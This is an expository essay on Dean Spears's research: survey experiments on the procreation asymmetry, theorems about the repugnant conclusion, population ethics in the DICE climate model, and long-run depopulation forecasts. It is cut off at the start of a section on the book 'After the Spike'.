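# Dean Spears on population ethics, depopulation and long-run futures

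## From child health in India to the ethics of population, up to 2020

Dean Spears is an economist and demographer who studies the health of children in India and the ethics of population size. The University of Texas at Austin lists him as an associate professor of economics. He directs the university's Population Wellbeing Initiative and is the founding executive director of r.i.c.e., a non-profit that does research and advocacy on children's health in India. The Austin Chronicle reported that Elon Musk's foundation gave the university $10 million for the initiative's research. An older biography from IZA, a network of labour economists, describes him as an affiliate of Princeton's Climate Futures Initiative. With Diane Coffey he wrote *Where India Goes* (2017), about why so many people in rural India defecate in the open and how this affects their children. A second book, *Air*, is about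 India's air pollution and the government's weak response to it.

Work of this kind soon raises questions in population ethics. A programme that keeps girls in school or offers contraception improves people's lives and also lowers the number of people born later. Anyone adding up its effects has to decide whether to count the people who will never exist because of it.

### Comparing populations of different sizes

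Economists mostly compare outcomes for a fixed set of people. Under the Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. The principle cannot rank the outcomes when a person exists in only one of them, because that person has no level of wellbeing in the other. Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. A rule that ranks whole populations from better to worse is called a social ordering, or an axiology in philosophy.

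The two best-known ways of ranking populations are total utilitarianism and average utilitarianism. Suppose 0 on a scale of wellbeing marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. World A has 10 people at level 8, and world B has 20 people at level 5. Total utilitarianism ranks populations by the sum of wellbeing, which puts B ahead of A, 100 to 80. Average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person, which puts A ahead of B, 8 to 5.

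Both have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Suppose a world Z has 10,000 people at level 0.01, whose lives are barely worth living. Its total is 100, so a total utilitarian must rank it above A. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for the general claim that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Spears later proved results about how many orderings share this feature. Averaging avoids ranking Z above A but has its own problem, which *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with a world of ten extremely unhappy people. If they are at level −10 and an eleventh person is added at −9, the average rises to about −9.9. On this view the world has improved, even though the only change is one more miserable person.

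Many philosophers would rather start from the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Jan Narveson summed up the second half in 1973, writing that we want people to be happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

The neutral half is hard to fit into any consistent ranking. Suppose that adding a child at level 5 leaves the world equally good, and so does adding the same child at level 7. Then the two resulting worlds must be equally good. But they contain the same people, and the child is better off at 7, so the Pareto principle implies that the second world is better. John Broome showed more generally in 2004 that a complete and transitive ordering that respects Pareto improvements has to take account of how well off possible people would be, even the very well-off ones. Defenders of the asymmetry such as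 Melinda Roberts and Johann Frick can avoid this contradiction by letting the comparison of two options depend on which other options are available, which economists normally refuse to allow.

The main reason to hold on to the asymmetry is that it seems obvious. Jeff McMahan, who named it in 1981, wrote that common sense approves of it, but when Spears took up the subject nobody had checked whether it does.

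### What survey respondents chose

In *Making people happy or making happy people*, Spears (2017) began with the broader question of whether a larger population of good lives is better, all else equal. In three of the studies, respondents chose between a smaller population with a higher average income and a larger population with a lower average income. Spears varied population size at random, and respondents were more likely, on average, to choose a population when it was larger. Women chose the larger, poorer populations less often than men did.

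In another study, respondents ranked six populations of either "10 billion" or "many more" people, whose lives were "bad", "good" or "excellent". Respondents could also call two populations equally good. Caviola and colleagues report that 46% ranked the larger population of excellent lives above the smaller one, but only 35% did so for good lives. For bad lives, 69% preferred the smaller population. Just 12% were indifferent to size when the quality of life was the same, as a strict average utilitarian would be.

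Spears concluded that population size is not neutral, and the 12% supports him. The figures give much less support to total utilitarianism. A total utilitarian would want more people in both of the happy cases, but fewer than half of the respondents did. Some of them were probably thinking about crowding, since their written comments mentioned overpopulation. Caviola and colleagues add that income is a poor measure of happiness and that "many more" does not specify a number.

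The second project was a survey, reported in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (Spears 2019), which *Economics and Philosophy* printed in 2020. Spears recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read about a happy couple with two children who cannot decide whether to conceive a third. They then saw seven possible facts in random order and said whether each was an ethical reason for having the child, an ethical reason against, or irrelevant. Spears was interested in two of the facts: that the child would have an especially good life, well worth living, and that it would have an especially bad one, not worth living. He included the other five, such as a coming inheritance or a talent for sports, to help people get used to an odd question. He dropped the 10.1% who gave perverse answers, for example that a good life counts against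 having the child. A follow-up survey with new respondents used only the two key facts and a nine-point scale.

| What respondents treated as morally relevant | Three options (232 people) | Nine-point scale (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the good life and the bad life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life (the asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

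So few respondents expressed the asymmetry that Spears could not statistically distinguish their share from the share who thought neither fact mattered. Men and women differed here too, with about 84% of men and 67% of women in the three-option survey saying that both facts counted. Spears had not designed the study to explain this gap, but he pointed out that the burdens of bearing and raising children fall mostly on women and that men may underrate them.

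Spears also wanted to know what kind of thinking produced the answers. The psychologist Joshua Greene holds that moral judgments come from two processes, a fast, automatic, emotional one and a slow, deliberate one. Spears suspected that the asymmetry is a gut reaction that people tend to abandon on reflection. To measure reflection he used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. (If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, though 10 is the tempting answer.) He also randomised whether the good life or the bad life came first, because he thought people who had just said a bad life matters would stop to ask whether a good one does.

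In the three-option group, about 80% of respondents who saw the bad life first said both facts mattered, compared with about 68% of those who saw the good life first. Nearly all of this effect came from people who did badly on the test. In the regression with controls, putting the good life first lowered the share by some 27 percentage points among people with no correct answers and by under 2 points among people with three. Spears has since written, in summing up his findings, that people who got the sums right were more likely to reject the asymmetry. For this first survey, his appendix shows that the order affected high scorers less, but not that they were more opposed to the asymmetry. Among respondents who saw the bad life first, the share saying both facts mattered fell by about 7 points with each extra correct answer, and among the rest it barely varied with the score.

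In a further experiment in early 2015, each of 426 people learned that the child's life would certainly be at one randomly drawn rung of a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Each extra rung raised the share who counted this in favour of having the child by about 5 percentage points and lowered the share who counted it against by about 9. People therefore distinguished between good lives and great ones, which they should not do if a life's goodness gives no reason at all to create it. The larger effect on the share who counted it against is consistent with a weaker asymmetry, in which happiness counts for less than misery, but Spears warns against reading much into the size of these effects because respondents may interpret the ladder differently.

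Half of the group took the reflection test before the question about the child. For them, a better life counted more strongly in favour, as his theory predicted. But the p-value was 0.077, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the result only weakly supports the claim that reflection caused the difference.

### Whether such answers bear on ethics

Jonas Aaron, then a graduate student in Munich, criticised the design in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (2022), arguing that the three-quarters figure does not measure what Spears takes it to measure. The couple is undecided, presumably because they worry that the child might be ill or that the other two might get less attention. News that the child will be very happy removes some of these worries. The child's happiness may also offset the bad things that any life contains without being a reason to create that life, a role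 philosophers call dampening. A respondent who believes in the asymmetry could accept all of this and, with only three options, would probably tick "reason in favour". A happy child would also bring joy to its family. Spears had tried to exclude effects on the family in an extra experiment with 264 people, half of whom read that everyone else would be just as well off either way. The instruction made no difference to the results, but as Aaron notes, it leaves open what the parents themselves believe.

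Aaron's most telling observation is that in Spears's own ladder experiments, support for counting the child's happiness in favour never rose above roughly 47% overall, even for the best possible life. This is far below the first surveys, where almost four in five respondents counted a good life as relevant. Two design changes could explain part of the drop. Respondents saw a single life instead of a good one and a bad one in the same questionnaire, and the option "irrelevant" carried a note that the fact might still matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality. Whatever the cause, the three-quarters figure seems to depend on the particular way the question was asked.

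In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) conceded that the true share "is almost certainly not a number in my paper". He wrote that he had meant to challenge the claim that a robust and widely shared intuition supports the asymmetry, not to prove the asymmetry false by survey, because good arguments had already done that. He argued that whether a quarter, a half or three-quarters of people have the intuition, support for it is partial and changes with the wording, and the asymmetry's defenders have little else to offer. He also asked whether an intuition that needs a philosopher's distinctions to bring it out ever came before theory.

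This reply seems right as far as it goes, since an argument that relies on an intuition everyone shares is weak if many people don't share it. But the reply also weakens the opposite view, which is just as sensitive to wording. Spears chooses between the two by appealing to principles such as Pareto and rationality, which he says are robustly intuitive and mutually coherent. In a footnote he admits that the claim about intuition rests on his informal experience with population experts and on a guess about what careful experiments would find.

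A more basic objection is that common intuitions are not evidence of what is right. Researchers who run these surveys tend to agree that popular reactions should not settle the matter. A participant in the discussion under *The psychology of population ethics* warned against accepting lay reactions or basing policy on them, because most people have never thought about the questions and change their answers after reasoning more carefully. Spears accepts that no moral conclusion follows from survey data alone. In the asymmetry paper he adds a premise from Greene, that we should trust gut reactions on problems with which evolution, culture or personal experience has given us practice, and rely on careful reasoning for the rest. Choosing the size of the human population is a very unfamiliar problem, so someone who accepts the premise has a reason to discount the asymmetry if it really is a gut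 reaction. The evidence that it is one has a p-value of 0.077, which misses the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Later experiments support his main finding better than his psychological explanation. Across nine studies with 5,776 participants, Caviola and colleagues found that people think it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, and that they care about both total and average happiness. Some judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, though prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total. In *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026), the largest group of participants, 39.2%, maximised total welfare, and the others' choices varied widely.

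### An ethical choice inside a climate model

Economists who calculate the best price for carbon emissions have to put some value on future people, even though philosophers haven't agreed on one. By 2017, economists had done so for years without much discussion. In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017) changed that value to see what effect this had. Spears was one of the three authors who contributed equally.

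They used the 2013 version of DICE, a climate-economy model built by the economist William Nordhaus. The user supplies a population path. Population, capital and technology determine output, output produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a higher temperature destroys a percentage of later output. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage later. Spears described the difficulty in the Daily Texan's *Research paper considers climate change in context of population ethics* (2017) as a trade-off between milder climate change and some near-term growth and poverty reduction. The computer searches for the path of carbon prices that maximizes an ethical objective.

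That objective is the second input. Write N for the number of people alive in a period, u(c) for the wellbeing that average consumption gives, and β for the discount factor that shrinks the weight of later periods. The two versions are:

- total: the sum over all periods of β × N × u(c)
- average: the sum over all periods of β × u(c)

The only difference is N. (There are other ways to build an average objective, such as dividing all wellbeing over time by the number of people who ever live.) With N in the formula, a growing population gives later periods more weight, which counteracts discounting. Switching between the United Nations' high and low projections, extended to 2200, changed the best policy about as much as moving the yearly rate of pure time preference between 0.1% and 1.5%. Climate economists had argued over that range for a decade but had hardly discussed population.

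Under the total objective, the best carbon price for 2025 was 85% higher on the high population projection than on the low one, and for 2050 it was 120% higher. Under the average objective, the difference was 5% in 2025 and grew only later, as the larger population's extra emissions built up. The best plan for a larger population also had a *lower* peak temperature, because stopping emissions sooner does more good when more people could be harmed.

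Scovronick and colleagues then asked whether slower population growth would be worthwhile as climate policy. They limited warming to 2°C or 3°C and compared the UN's medium population projection with its low one. Under the total objective, the smaller population saved tens of billions of dollars a year in the near term, more than enough to pay for the education and family planning programmes that might bring it about. Under the average objective, it saved almost nothing until much later.

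But these savings leave out the people who are never born. With the medium population path set at 100, the low path scored 100.6 under the average objective and 40.4 under the total objective, while the high path scored 99.5 and 192.3. The exact percentages depend on where the model places the zero of wellbeing, which is contested. Under the total objective, then, a smaller population brought large early savings but ranked far worse overall, unless fewer people brought average gains that DICE leaves out.

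Many writers on climate recommended slower population growth. Justifying that advice within a standard model required something like the average objective, but every leading model used the total one. The authors concluded that anyone who accepted both the model and the advice had to change one of them, or show that smaller populations help people in other ways. Schooling and family planning are justified on other grounds, and Princeton University (2017) presented the climate savings as an additional reason for such programmes if society chooses not to value population size itself.

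The numbers are dated, since they come from a 2013 model and from 2015 population projections, whose high and low versions differed most in growth in sub-Saharan Africa. The model also ignored age structure and urbanisation, and it took population as given, so a warmer climate could not change how many children people had. The N in the formula still matters, because it will make the total and average objectives diverge in any such model. Separately, Spears soon came to think that a smaller population would do very little to cool the planet.

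## The repugnant conclusion: proofs and a joint statement, 2018 to 2025

The best-known reason for keeping population size out of the objective is that total utilitarianism implies the repugnant conclusion. For decades, economists and philosophers looked for a social ordering that avoids this conclusion and has no comparable fault, but they kept proving that avoiding it requires accepting some other unwelcome implication. In 1989, for example, Yew-Kwang Ng showed that such an ordering must sometimes either count adding a happy person as making things worse or fail to rank a population with equal welfare above one of the same size with unequal welfare and a lower average.

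Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson came to think that the search for a way to avoid the repugnant conclusion was misguided. In a 2018 working paper, *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable*, they argued that all the leading orderings, including average utilitarianism, have the problem. They formalized the argument in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021) by changing the usual definition of the repugnant conclusion and proving a theorem about the new one.

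### A wider definition

Economists usually say that an ordering of populations implies the repugnant conclusion if, for any number of people at any high level of wellbeing and any level ε above zero, however small, it ranks some number of people at level ε as better. The two populations have nobody in common.

Real choices always leave some lives unaffected, because the people who have already died will have lived the same lives whatever anyone decides now. Spears and Budolfson therefore let both options include the same unaffected background population, which may be empty. On their definition, an ordering implies the repugnant conclusion if, for any group of excellent lives and any ε, there is some background to which adding enough ε-lives is better than adding the excellent lives. They made the same change to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's "very repugnant conclusion", in which any number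 of lives full of suffering are added along with the ε-lives.

Suppose the background is 1,000 people at level −10.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| People added | 10 at level 100 | 10 at −100 and 10,000 at 0.1 |
| Everyone, including the background | 1,010 | 11,010 |
| Total wellbeing | −9,000 | −10,000 |
| Average wellbeing | −8.91 | −0.91 |

Average utilitarianism ranks B above A, although B has ten terrible lives and ten thousand barely good ones in place of ten wonderful ones. This is an instance of the very repugnant conclusion on the wider definition, with ε at 0.1. Total utilitarianism ranks A higher. Without the background, the averages would be 100 for A and 0 for B, and average utilitarianism would rank A higher too. (One instance is not enough to meet the definition, which requires a suitable background and number of ε-lives for every choice of the other quantities.)

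Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, independently found the same effect and explained why it occurs. When the background is large, average utilitarianism behaves like a rule that adds up how far each new person is above the background average. In the example, the ten people in A are each 110 points above it, for a total of 1,100. In B, the terrible lives subtract 900 and the barely good ones add 101,000, for a total of 100,100. By the same reasoning, adding 100,000 people at level −1, whose lives are all worse than nothing, would rank above A.

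Bill Anglin had already shown in 1977 that total and average utilitarianism both imply something equivalent to the wider repugnant conclusion. Spears and Budolfson extended this result to the very repugnant version and to a much larger set of orderings.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns any ordering that meets four conditions:

- **Social order.** The ordering can compare any two populations, and its comparisons are transitive.
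- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who has which level of wellbeing.
- **Aggregation.** Take any population v, any level ξ and any small amount δ. If enough people at level ξ join v, the result is worse than a population of the same size with everyone at ξ + δ, and better than one with everyone at ξ − δ. A small enough minority therefore has little effect on the ranking.
- **At least one "sign axiom".** The first, egalitarian dominance, ranks a larger, equal population at a higher positive level above a smaller, equal one at a lower positive level. The second ranks any equal population at a positive level above any equal population at a negative level.

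Every such ordering implies the very repugnant conclusion. The proof starts with a very large background population whose members are all at some level ν below ε. By Aggregation, adding the excellent lives to this background gives a population that is worse than one of the same size with everyone at ν + δ. Adding the terrible lives and a huge number of ε-lives instead gives a population that is better than one with everyone at ε − δ, again by Aggregation. If δ is small enough, ε − δ is higher than ν + δ, so by a sign axiom the equal population at ε − δ is better than the one at ν + δ. By transitivity, adding the terrible lives and the ε-lives is better than adding the excellent ones.

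If the ordering satisfies egalitarian dominance, the background can consist of people with lives worth living, such as 100,000 people at level 0.01. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about 0.02, while adding ten at −100 and a million at 0.1 raises it to about 0.09.

In both examples the background people are worse off than those with ε-lives, which is necessary for average utilitarianism to imply the repugnant conclusion. If the background average lies between ε and the level of the excellent lives, adding the excellent lives never lowers the average and adding ε-lives always does. Past lives are a good reason to allow a background in the definition, but the background in the proof is invented. Parfit's own case is just as imaginary, so this doesn't defeat the argument. But it means that an average utilitarian has little reason to worry about the theorem in practice, unless past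 lives were on average barely worth living or worse.

### Orderings the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers total, average and variable-value utilitarianism, along with versions of them that give extra weight to the worse off. It does not cover three well-known alternatives. Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member, violates Aggregation. Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which orders people from worst off to best off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before, also violates Aggregation. Critical-level utilitarianism, which counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive threshold, violates both sign axioms.

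To include these, Spears and Budolfson widened the definition again. In the "extended" very repugnant conclusion, the tiny benefits can also go to people who already exist, with at most one benefit of size ε per person. They proved that an ordering implies this conclusion if it satisfies social order, anonymity, continuity, the Pareto principle for populations of equal size, and only the first half of Aggregation. Under maximin, for example, with one person at −200 in the background, creating ten people at −100 and raising that person to −199.9 ranks above creating ten people at 100, because the worst-off person is slightly better off.

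This second result is less persuasive. A defender of maximin would say that the view's purpose is to help the worst-off person, and the example has no vast number of barely good lives to outweigh the excellent ones. Spears and Budolfson concede that the extended conclusion looks awkward and is hard to evaluate. Their point about critical-level views is stronger, since these views can rank a smaller and worse-off population above a larger and better-off one. If the critical level is 5, ten people at level 1 score −40 and a hundred people at level 4 score −100.

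### How close variable-value views are to totalism

Variable-value views are a compromise between total and average utilitarianism. An extra life adds nearly its full value in a small population and less as the population grows, so that no number of barely good lives can add up to more than a fixed limit. These views avoid the repugnant conclusion as economists usually define it. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson accepted that definition for the sake of argument and asked how quickly the value of an extra life can fall.

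In one of the two views they tested, the value of a population is its average wellbeing multiplied by 1 − e^(−N/α), where N is the number of people who ever live. This rule is close to total utilitarianism when α is very large compared with N, and close to average utilitarianism when α is small.

Spears and Stefánsson set α using a single judgment about a case in which humanity's future is vast and most people in it are much better off than anyone now. They expect readers to agree that adding one more happy professor from a rich country today, with no effect on anyone else, would not make the history of the world worse. In their example, 120 billion past people have an average welfare of 1, a billion people with excellent present-day lives are at 2, and a trillion future people are at 10. The average is about 9, so adding the professor, at level 2, lowers it. The addition avoids counting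 as a loss only if α is at least 2.35 trillion.

They then returned to Parfit's comparison between 10 billion very well-off people and a larger population whose lives are 1% as good. Total utilitarianism ranks the larger population higher once it passes 1 trillion people. With the same calibration, the threshold is 1.30 trillion for the variable-value view and 1.13 trillion for rank-discounted utilitarianism. Someone who finds the first threshold repugnant has little reason to accept the other two.

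The method comes from the economist Matthew Rabin's work on risk, which showed how a modest-looking attitude to small changes can commit someone to an extreme attitude to large ones. For example, a person who maximises expected utility and always refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or win $105 must also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $2,000 or win any amount, however large.

The agreement with total utilitarianism has limits. With α at its minimum, it would take about 4.5 trillion lives 0.5% as good as the excellent ones to outweigh them, compared with 2 trillion under total utilitarianism, and at 0.4% no number would be enough. If a life barely worth living is far less than 1% as good as an excellent one, this view still avoids the cases that bother people most.

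The result also depends on the imagined future, since the number of people who have lived so far would not be enough to produce it. Spears and Stefánsson reply that the future need not turn out this way, as long as readers would stand by their judgment about the professor if it did. They concede that one way to avoid the result is to cap how much any person's wellbeing can contribute. Under such a cap, large gains to people who are already very well off would eventually count for nothing.

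In an early draft of *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) announced a result for every variable-value view that sometimes counts adding a happy life as a loss. The final version covers only two leading views, and they describe its results as "merely suggestive". The argument does not apply to critical-level views, because the value these views give to an extra person does not depend on who else exists.

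### The statement by 29 scholars

In April 2021 the philosophy journal *Utilitas* published a joint statement by 29 researchers, mostly economists and philosophers, with Spears as corresponding author. The signatories included Ng, and also Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber, who had devised rank-discounted utilitarianism and shown that it escapes Parfit's version of the repugnant conclusion. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreed on three things:

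- An ordering is not inadequate just because it implies the repugnant conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.
- Other properties of orderings matter and may prove decisive.

The joint statement does not endorse the repugnant conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy. It takes a position on whether avoiding the conclusion is necessary, but not on whether avoiding it is desirable.

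The signatories' reasons differed. Some think that intuitions about enormous numbers of people are unreliable, or that people imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad life. Others accept the repugnant conclusion because the arguments for it are strong, or think it will never affect a real choice. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning before one chooses an ordering. Each signatory endorsed at least one of these arguments, and some rejected one or more of the others.

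Some readers complained that a list of signatories is not an argument. In an online discussion, one worried that such joint papers put social pressure on other researchers and, unlike a survey, leave out everyone who disagrees. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint papers are normal in a field that includes economists and addresses policy.

The complaint is partly right, because the statement mostly summarises arguments that had appeared elsewhere, and the number of names does not make those arguments stronger. But much of the literature rested on the assumption that an acceptable theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion, and the signatures are good evidence that many leading specialists disagree. They don't show how many others would have refused to sign.

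### Whether avoiding it should still guide theory

Spears and Budolfson go further than the statement. They argue that if implying the usual repugnant conclusion disqualifies an ordering, then implying the same thing with a background population must also disqualify it, since the presence of unaffected people does not make the choice any less repugnant. But this would disqualify nearly every ordering that anyone defends, which they find absurd, so they infer that implying the usual version is not disqualifying either. They conclude that the repugnant conclusion does not help in choosing between orderings.

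The argument works against a pass-or-fail test, which is all that Zuber and colleagues rejected, but it doesn't support the conclusion about guidance. All medicines have side effects, and doctors still prefer those with milder ones. Likewise, an ordering might have fewer or less terrible repugnant implications than its rivals. Spears and Budolfson point out that total and average utilitarianism each lead to some repugnant choices that the other avoids, so neither does better in every case. This is a strong reply to anyone who prefers average utilitarianism because of Parfit's example, but it doesn't settle how bad the various choices are.

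Teo Ajantaival makes this kind of comparison in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* (2022), a response to the 2018 working paper. He defends "minimalist" views, on which only reducing suffering or similar problems matters in itself. On such a view, no number of barely good lives can compensate for a terrible one, so the very repugnant conclusion does not follow. The view violates Aggregation, as the 2021 theorem uses the term. If lives at levels 4 and 5 contain no suffering, it implies that a world with one tortured person and any number of people at level 5 is worse than a world with everyone at level 4.

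Minimalist views have troubling implications too. Some imply that creating many terrible lives can be an improvement if it slightly reduces the suffering of each person in a large enough population. Ajantaival accepts this but finds it less repugnant, because nobody has to suffer just to give others extra pleasure. He also describes versions that give absolute priority to preventing unbearable suffering, so that milder pains can never add up to outweigh it.

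His comparison depends heavily on the premise that failing to create wonderful lives is no loss. Anyone who thinks it is good to create happy people, as participants did in the surveys by Caviola and colleagues, will think minimalist views have a further drawback that he omits. His argument still shows that "every plausible ordering" in the original claim means every ordering that satisfies certain axioms, and that a suffering-focused critic can reject those axioms on principle.

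In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) restated the case for an audience of philosophers and answered a related proposal that some goods are superior to any amount of others. If opera is a superior good, and muzak and potatoes are inferior ones, then giving one person another minute of opera could justify replacing everyone else's pleasant lives with lives of severe intestinal pain. This is a serious problem for views with superior goods, but not for Ajantaival's priority for preventing extreme suffering, which would forbid the pain. Spears returned to the repugnant conclusion in an appendix to *After the Spike* (2025), his book on depopulation with the economist Michael Geruso.

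Norihito Sakamoto poses a more technical challenge in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2024). The sadistic conclusion is that adding unhappy people can be better than adding happy ones. Average utilitarianism implies this because, if ten people are at level 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding a hundred people at 1 lowers it to about 1.8. Sakamoto constructed an ordering that avoids both conclusions and satisfies anonymity, the Pareto principle, continuity and a standard axiom in favour of equality. The ordering scores a population by adding two numbers. The first rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's wellbeing, which is zero if anyone's wellbeing is zero or below.

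Sakamoto uses the usual definition of the repugnant conclusion, without a background population, so his result does not contradict Spears and Budolfson's theorem. His ordering illustrates their point. If the background includes a single person at level zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever else happens. The ranking then depends only on a sum over everyone's wellbeing, and enough barely good lives outrank any number of excellent ones. Sakamoto himself calls the ordering unacceptable, because adding one neutral life could ruin the value of a galaxy with trillions of happy people. He also proved that somewhat stronger versions of the two requirements are incompatible with standard axioms.

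The Handbook chapter also argues that policy rarely depends on which ordering is right. Budolfson and Spears argue that total and average utilitarianism both recommend cutting carbon emissions as fast as is politically possible. They make a similar argument about population size. An average over everyone who ever lives includes the people of the past, who were mostly worse off than people in the future are likely to be. If 100 past people lived at level 1, a future of 100 people at level 10 gives an overall average of 5.5, and a future of 1,000 people at level 9 gives about 8.3. Average utilitarianism therefore ranks the larger future higher, even though its people are worse off.

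This agreement depends on the future being better than the past and on averaging over all of history. The 2017 climate study instead averaged within each period, and the total and average objectives then ranked the smaller population differently.

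## The forecast of a shrinking world and the dispute over it, 2022 to 2026

Starting in 2022, Spears published a series of works on where birth rates are heading and whether a shrinking population would be bad. Much of the research came from the Population Wellbeing Initiative, the interdisciplinary group he directs in Austin. Its affiliates have projected the world's population centuries ahead, studied how childlessness contributes to low birth rates, and compared the effects of a shrinking population with those of a stable one.

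Elon Musk's foundation gave its $10 million in 2021, its largest donation to higher education at the time, according to The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk’s concerns over declining fertility*. Musk warns of "population collapse" and urges people to have several children. Spears also thinks low birth rates matter, but he denies there is an immediate crisis, believes couples should choose their own family size, favours freer migration and rejects a return to traditional roles for women.

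In a disclosure published with *Is Less Really More?*, a working paper on population and climate, Spears states that no funder influenced the findings or could review the paper beforehand. He also says the paper received no funding, but he and his co-authors credit the Musk Foundation on the title page with supporting the research. His surveys about population size and his first paper on the repugnant conclusion came out before the foundation's gift, so the money can't be the source of his views.

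### How the projection works

Most official forecasts stop at 2100. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10 billion in the 2080s, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington expects the peak in the 2060s. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) extends the forecasts by several centuries and includes scenarios in which fertility later recovers.

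They used a cohort-component model, a standard demographic tool that divides the population into age groups. At each step, everyone gets older, a fraction of each group dies, and women have children at the rate for their age. These children form the new youngest group. Because the girls alive today will be the mothers of the next few decades, a population can keep growing long after fertility falls below replacement, which demographers call population momentum.

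Replacement fertility is slightly above two children per woman because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. To have 100 daughters, 100 women need 205 children, plus one or two more to offset deaths in childhood. At 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, each generation is about 19% smaller than the last. After ten generations, or roughly three centuries, about 12% of the original number remain.

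In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears followed the UN's medium projection to 2100 and then assumed that every country would converge to the same low fertility rate. The world had about 140 million births in 2022.

| Long-run children per woman | Place with similar fertility | Share of all human births already past | Births fall below 20 million a year | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
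| 1.8 | South America | 77% | 2495 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 82% | 2345 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 85% | 2275 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 86% | 2240 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 86% | 2235 | 2270 |

If the world's fertility rate stayed at 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion births would follow the 120 billion that have already happened. Geruso and Spears use this calculation to show how soon the population could become small enough to be vulnerable to a disaster. They don't expect the calculation to hold until only one couple is left.

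They also say that the choice among these rates makes little difference. This is roughly true of the number of births still to come, but moving from 1.66 to 1.8 delays the fall in births below 20 million a year by 150 years. The decline is slower still when fertility is nearer to replacement. At a rate of 1.9, the population would shrink by about 0.2% a year. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Is Less Really More?* that, at this pace, the population would fall from today's 8 billion to about 5.5 billion by 2200.

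### Whether birth rates will recover

The projection assumes that fertility stays low for centuries. To see whether low fertility ever recovers, Geruso and Spears used completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year have over their lives. Annual rates can mislead because they drop when women merely postpone having children. Among women born since 1950, this lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with reliable records, and it has not risen back above two in any of them. It is 1.4 in Japan, 1.5 in Taiwan, 1.7 in Scotland and 1.8 in Canada. In *After the Spike*, Spears and Geruso count 26 countries and reach the same result.

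This record covers only a little more than a generation, in countries that went through many of the same social changes. Women born in 1950 finished having children in the 1990s, and nobody will know the final average for women born in 2000 until about 2045. The record is good evidence that fertility doesn't recover by itself within a few decades, but much weaker evidence about fertility in the 23rd century.

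The political communication scholar Dave Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, calls the forecast futurism disguised as social science. He imagines 2175, when the population has shrunk for almost a century to about 4.1 billion and there is far more housing than anyone needs. He suggests that people might respond by having slightly more children, which would be enough to stop the decline. Spears and Geruso cite the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who estimate a 90% chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300. Karpf replies that nobody has ever been good at predicting social behaviour a century ahead.

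Demographers have a good record over shorter periods. In 1990 the UN projected a 2025 population of 8.5 billion, which was off by 3.6%. But population momentum makes a 35-year forecast much easier than a longer one. The conditional claim that fertility below two means exponential decline is secure, but the 90% figure is much less so, because it applies to people whose grandparents are not yet alive.

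Karpf also argues that waiting does little harm, because low fertility today doesn't stop later generations from having larger families, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates. Spears and Geruso calculate that every decade of delay in starting a recovery makes the eventual stable population 8% smaller. Later generations could make up the difference by having more than two children on average for a while, though no country in the low-fertility record has yet returned even to two.

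Another possibility is that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will grow until they dominate the population. Arenberg and colleagues, including Spears and Geruso, examined this idea in 2022. It would happen only if the group's fertility stayed above replacement and most of its children kept to its way of life. In India, fertility has fallen in all sixteen groups they defined by religion, education and region. Studies of families also find only a weak link between parents' fertility and their children's. The economist Tom Vogl found that differences in fertility between families raise the average by about 4% in populations with fewer than three children per woman. Raising fertility from 1.66 children per woman to replacement would take an increase of almost a quarter.

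This makes a rescue by such groups unlikely in the next few centuries but doesn't rule one out later. Geruso and Spears cite simulations in which a small group with consistently very high fertility takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. That would be too late to prevent a steep decline, but it could be soon enough to keep the decline from being permanent.

### The three claims of *After the Spike*

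Spears and Geruso organise their book around three claims:

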